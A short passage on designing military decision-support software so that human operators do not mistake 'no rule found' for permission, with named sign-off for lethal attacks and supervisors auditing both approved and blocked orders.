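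It helps if the software separates explicit permission from the absence of a prohibition, but a busy operator may still read "no rule found" as "go ahead". The display could also list what nobody has checked, such as whether the treaties mention the weapon, or what the attack would do to the town's water supply after the war. For a lethal attack, the software could require a named person to answer each item before it accepts the order. People can start answering these items without thinking, so supervisors would need to sample the approved attacks as well as the blocked ones.
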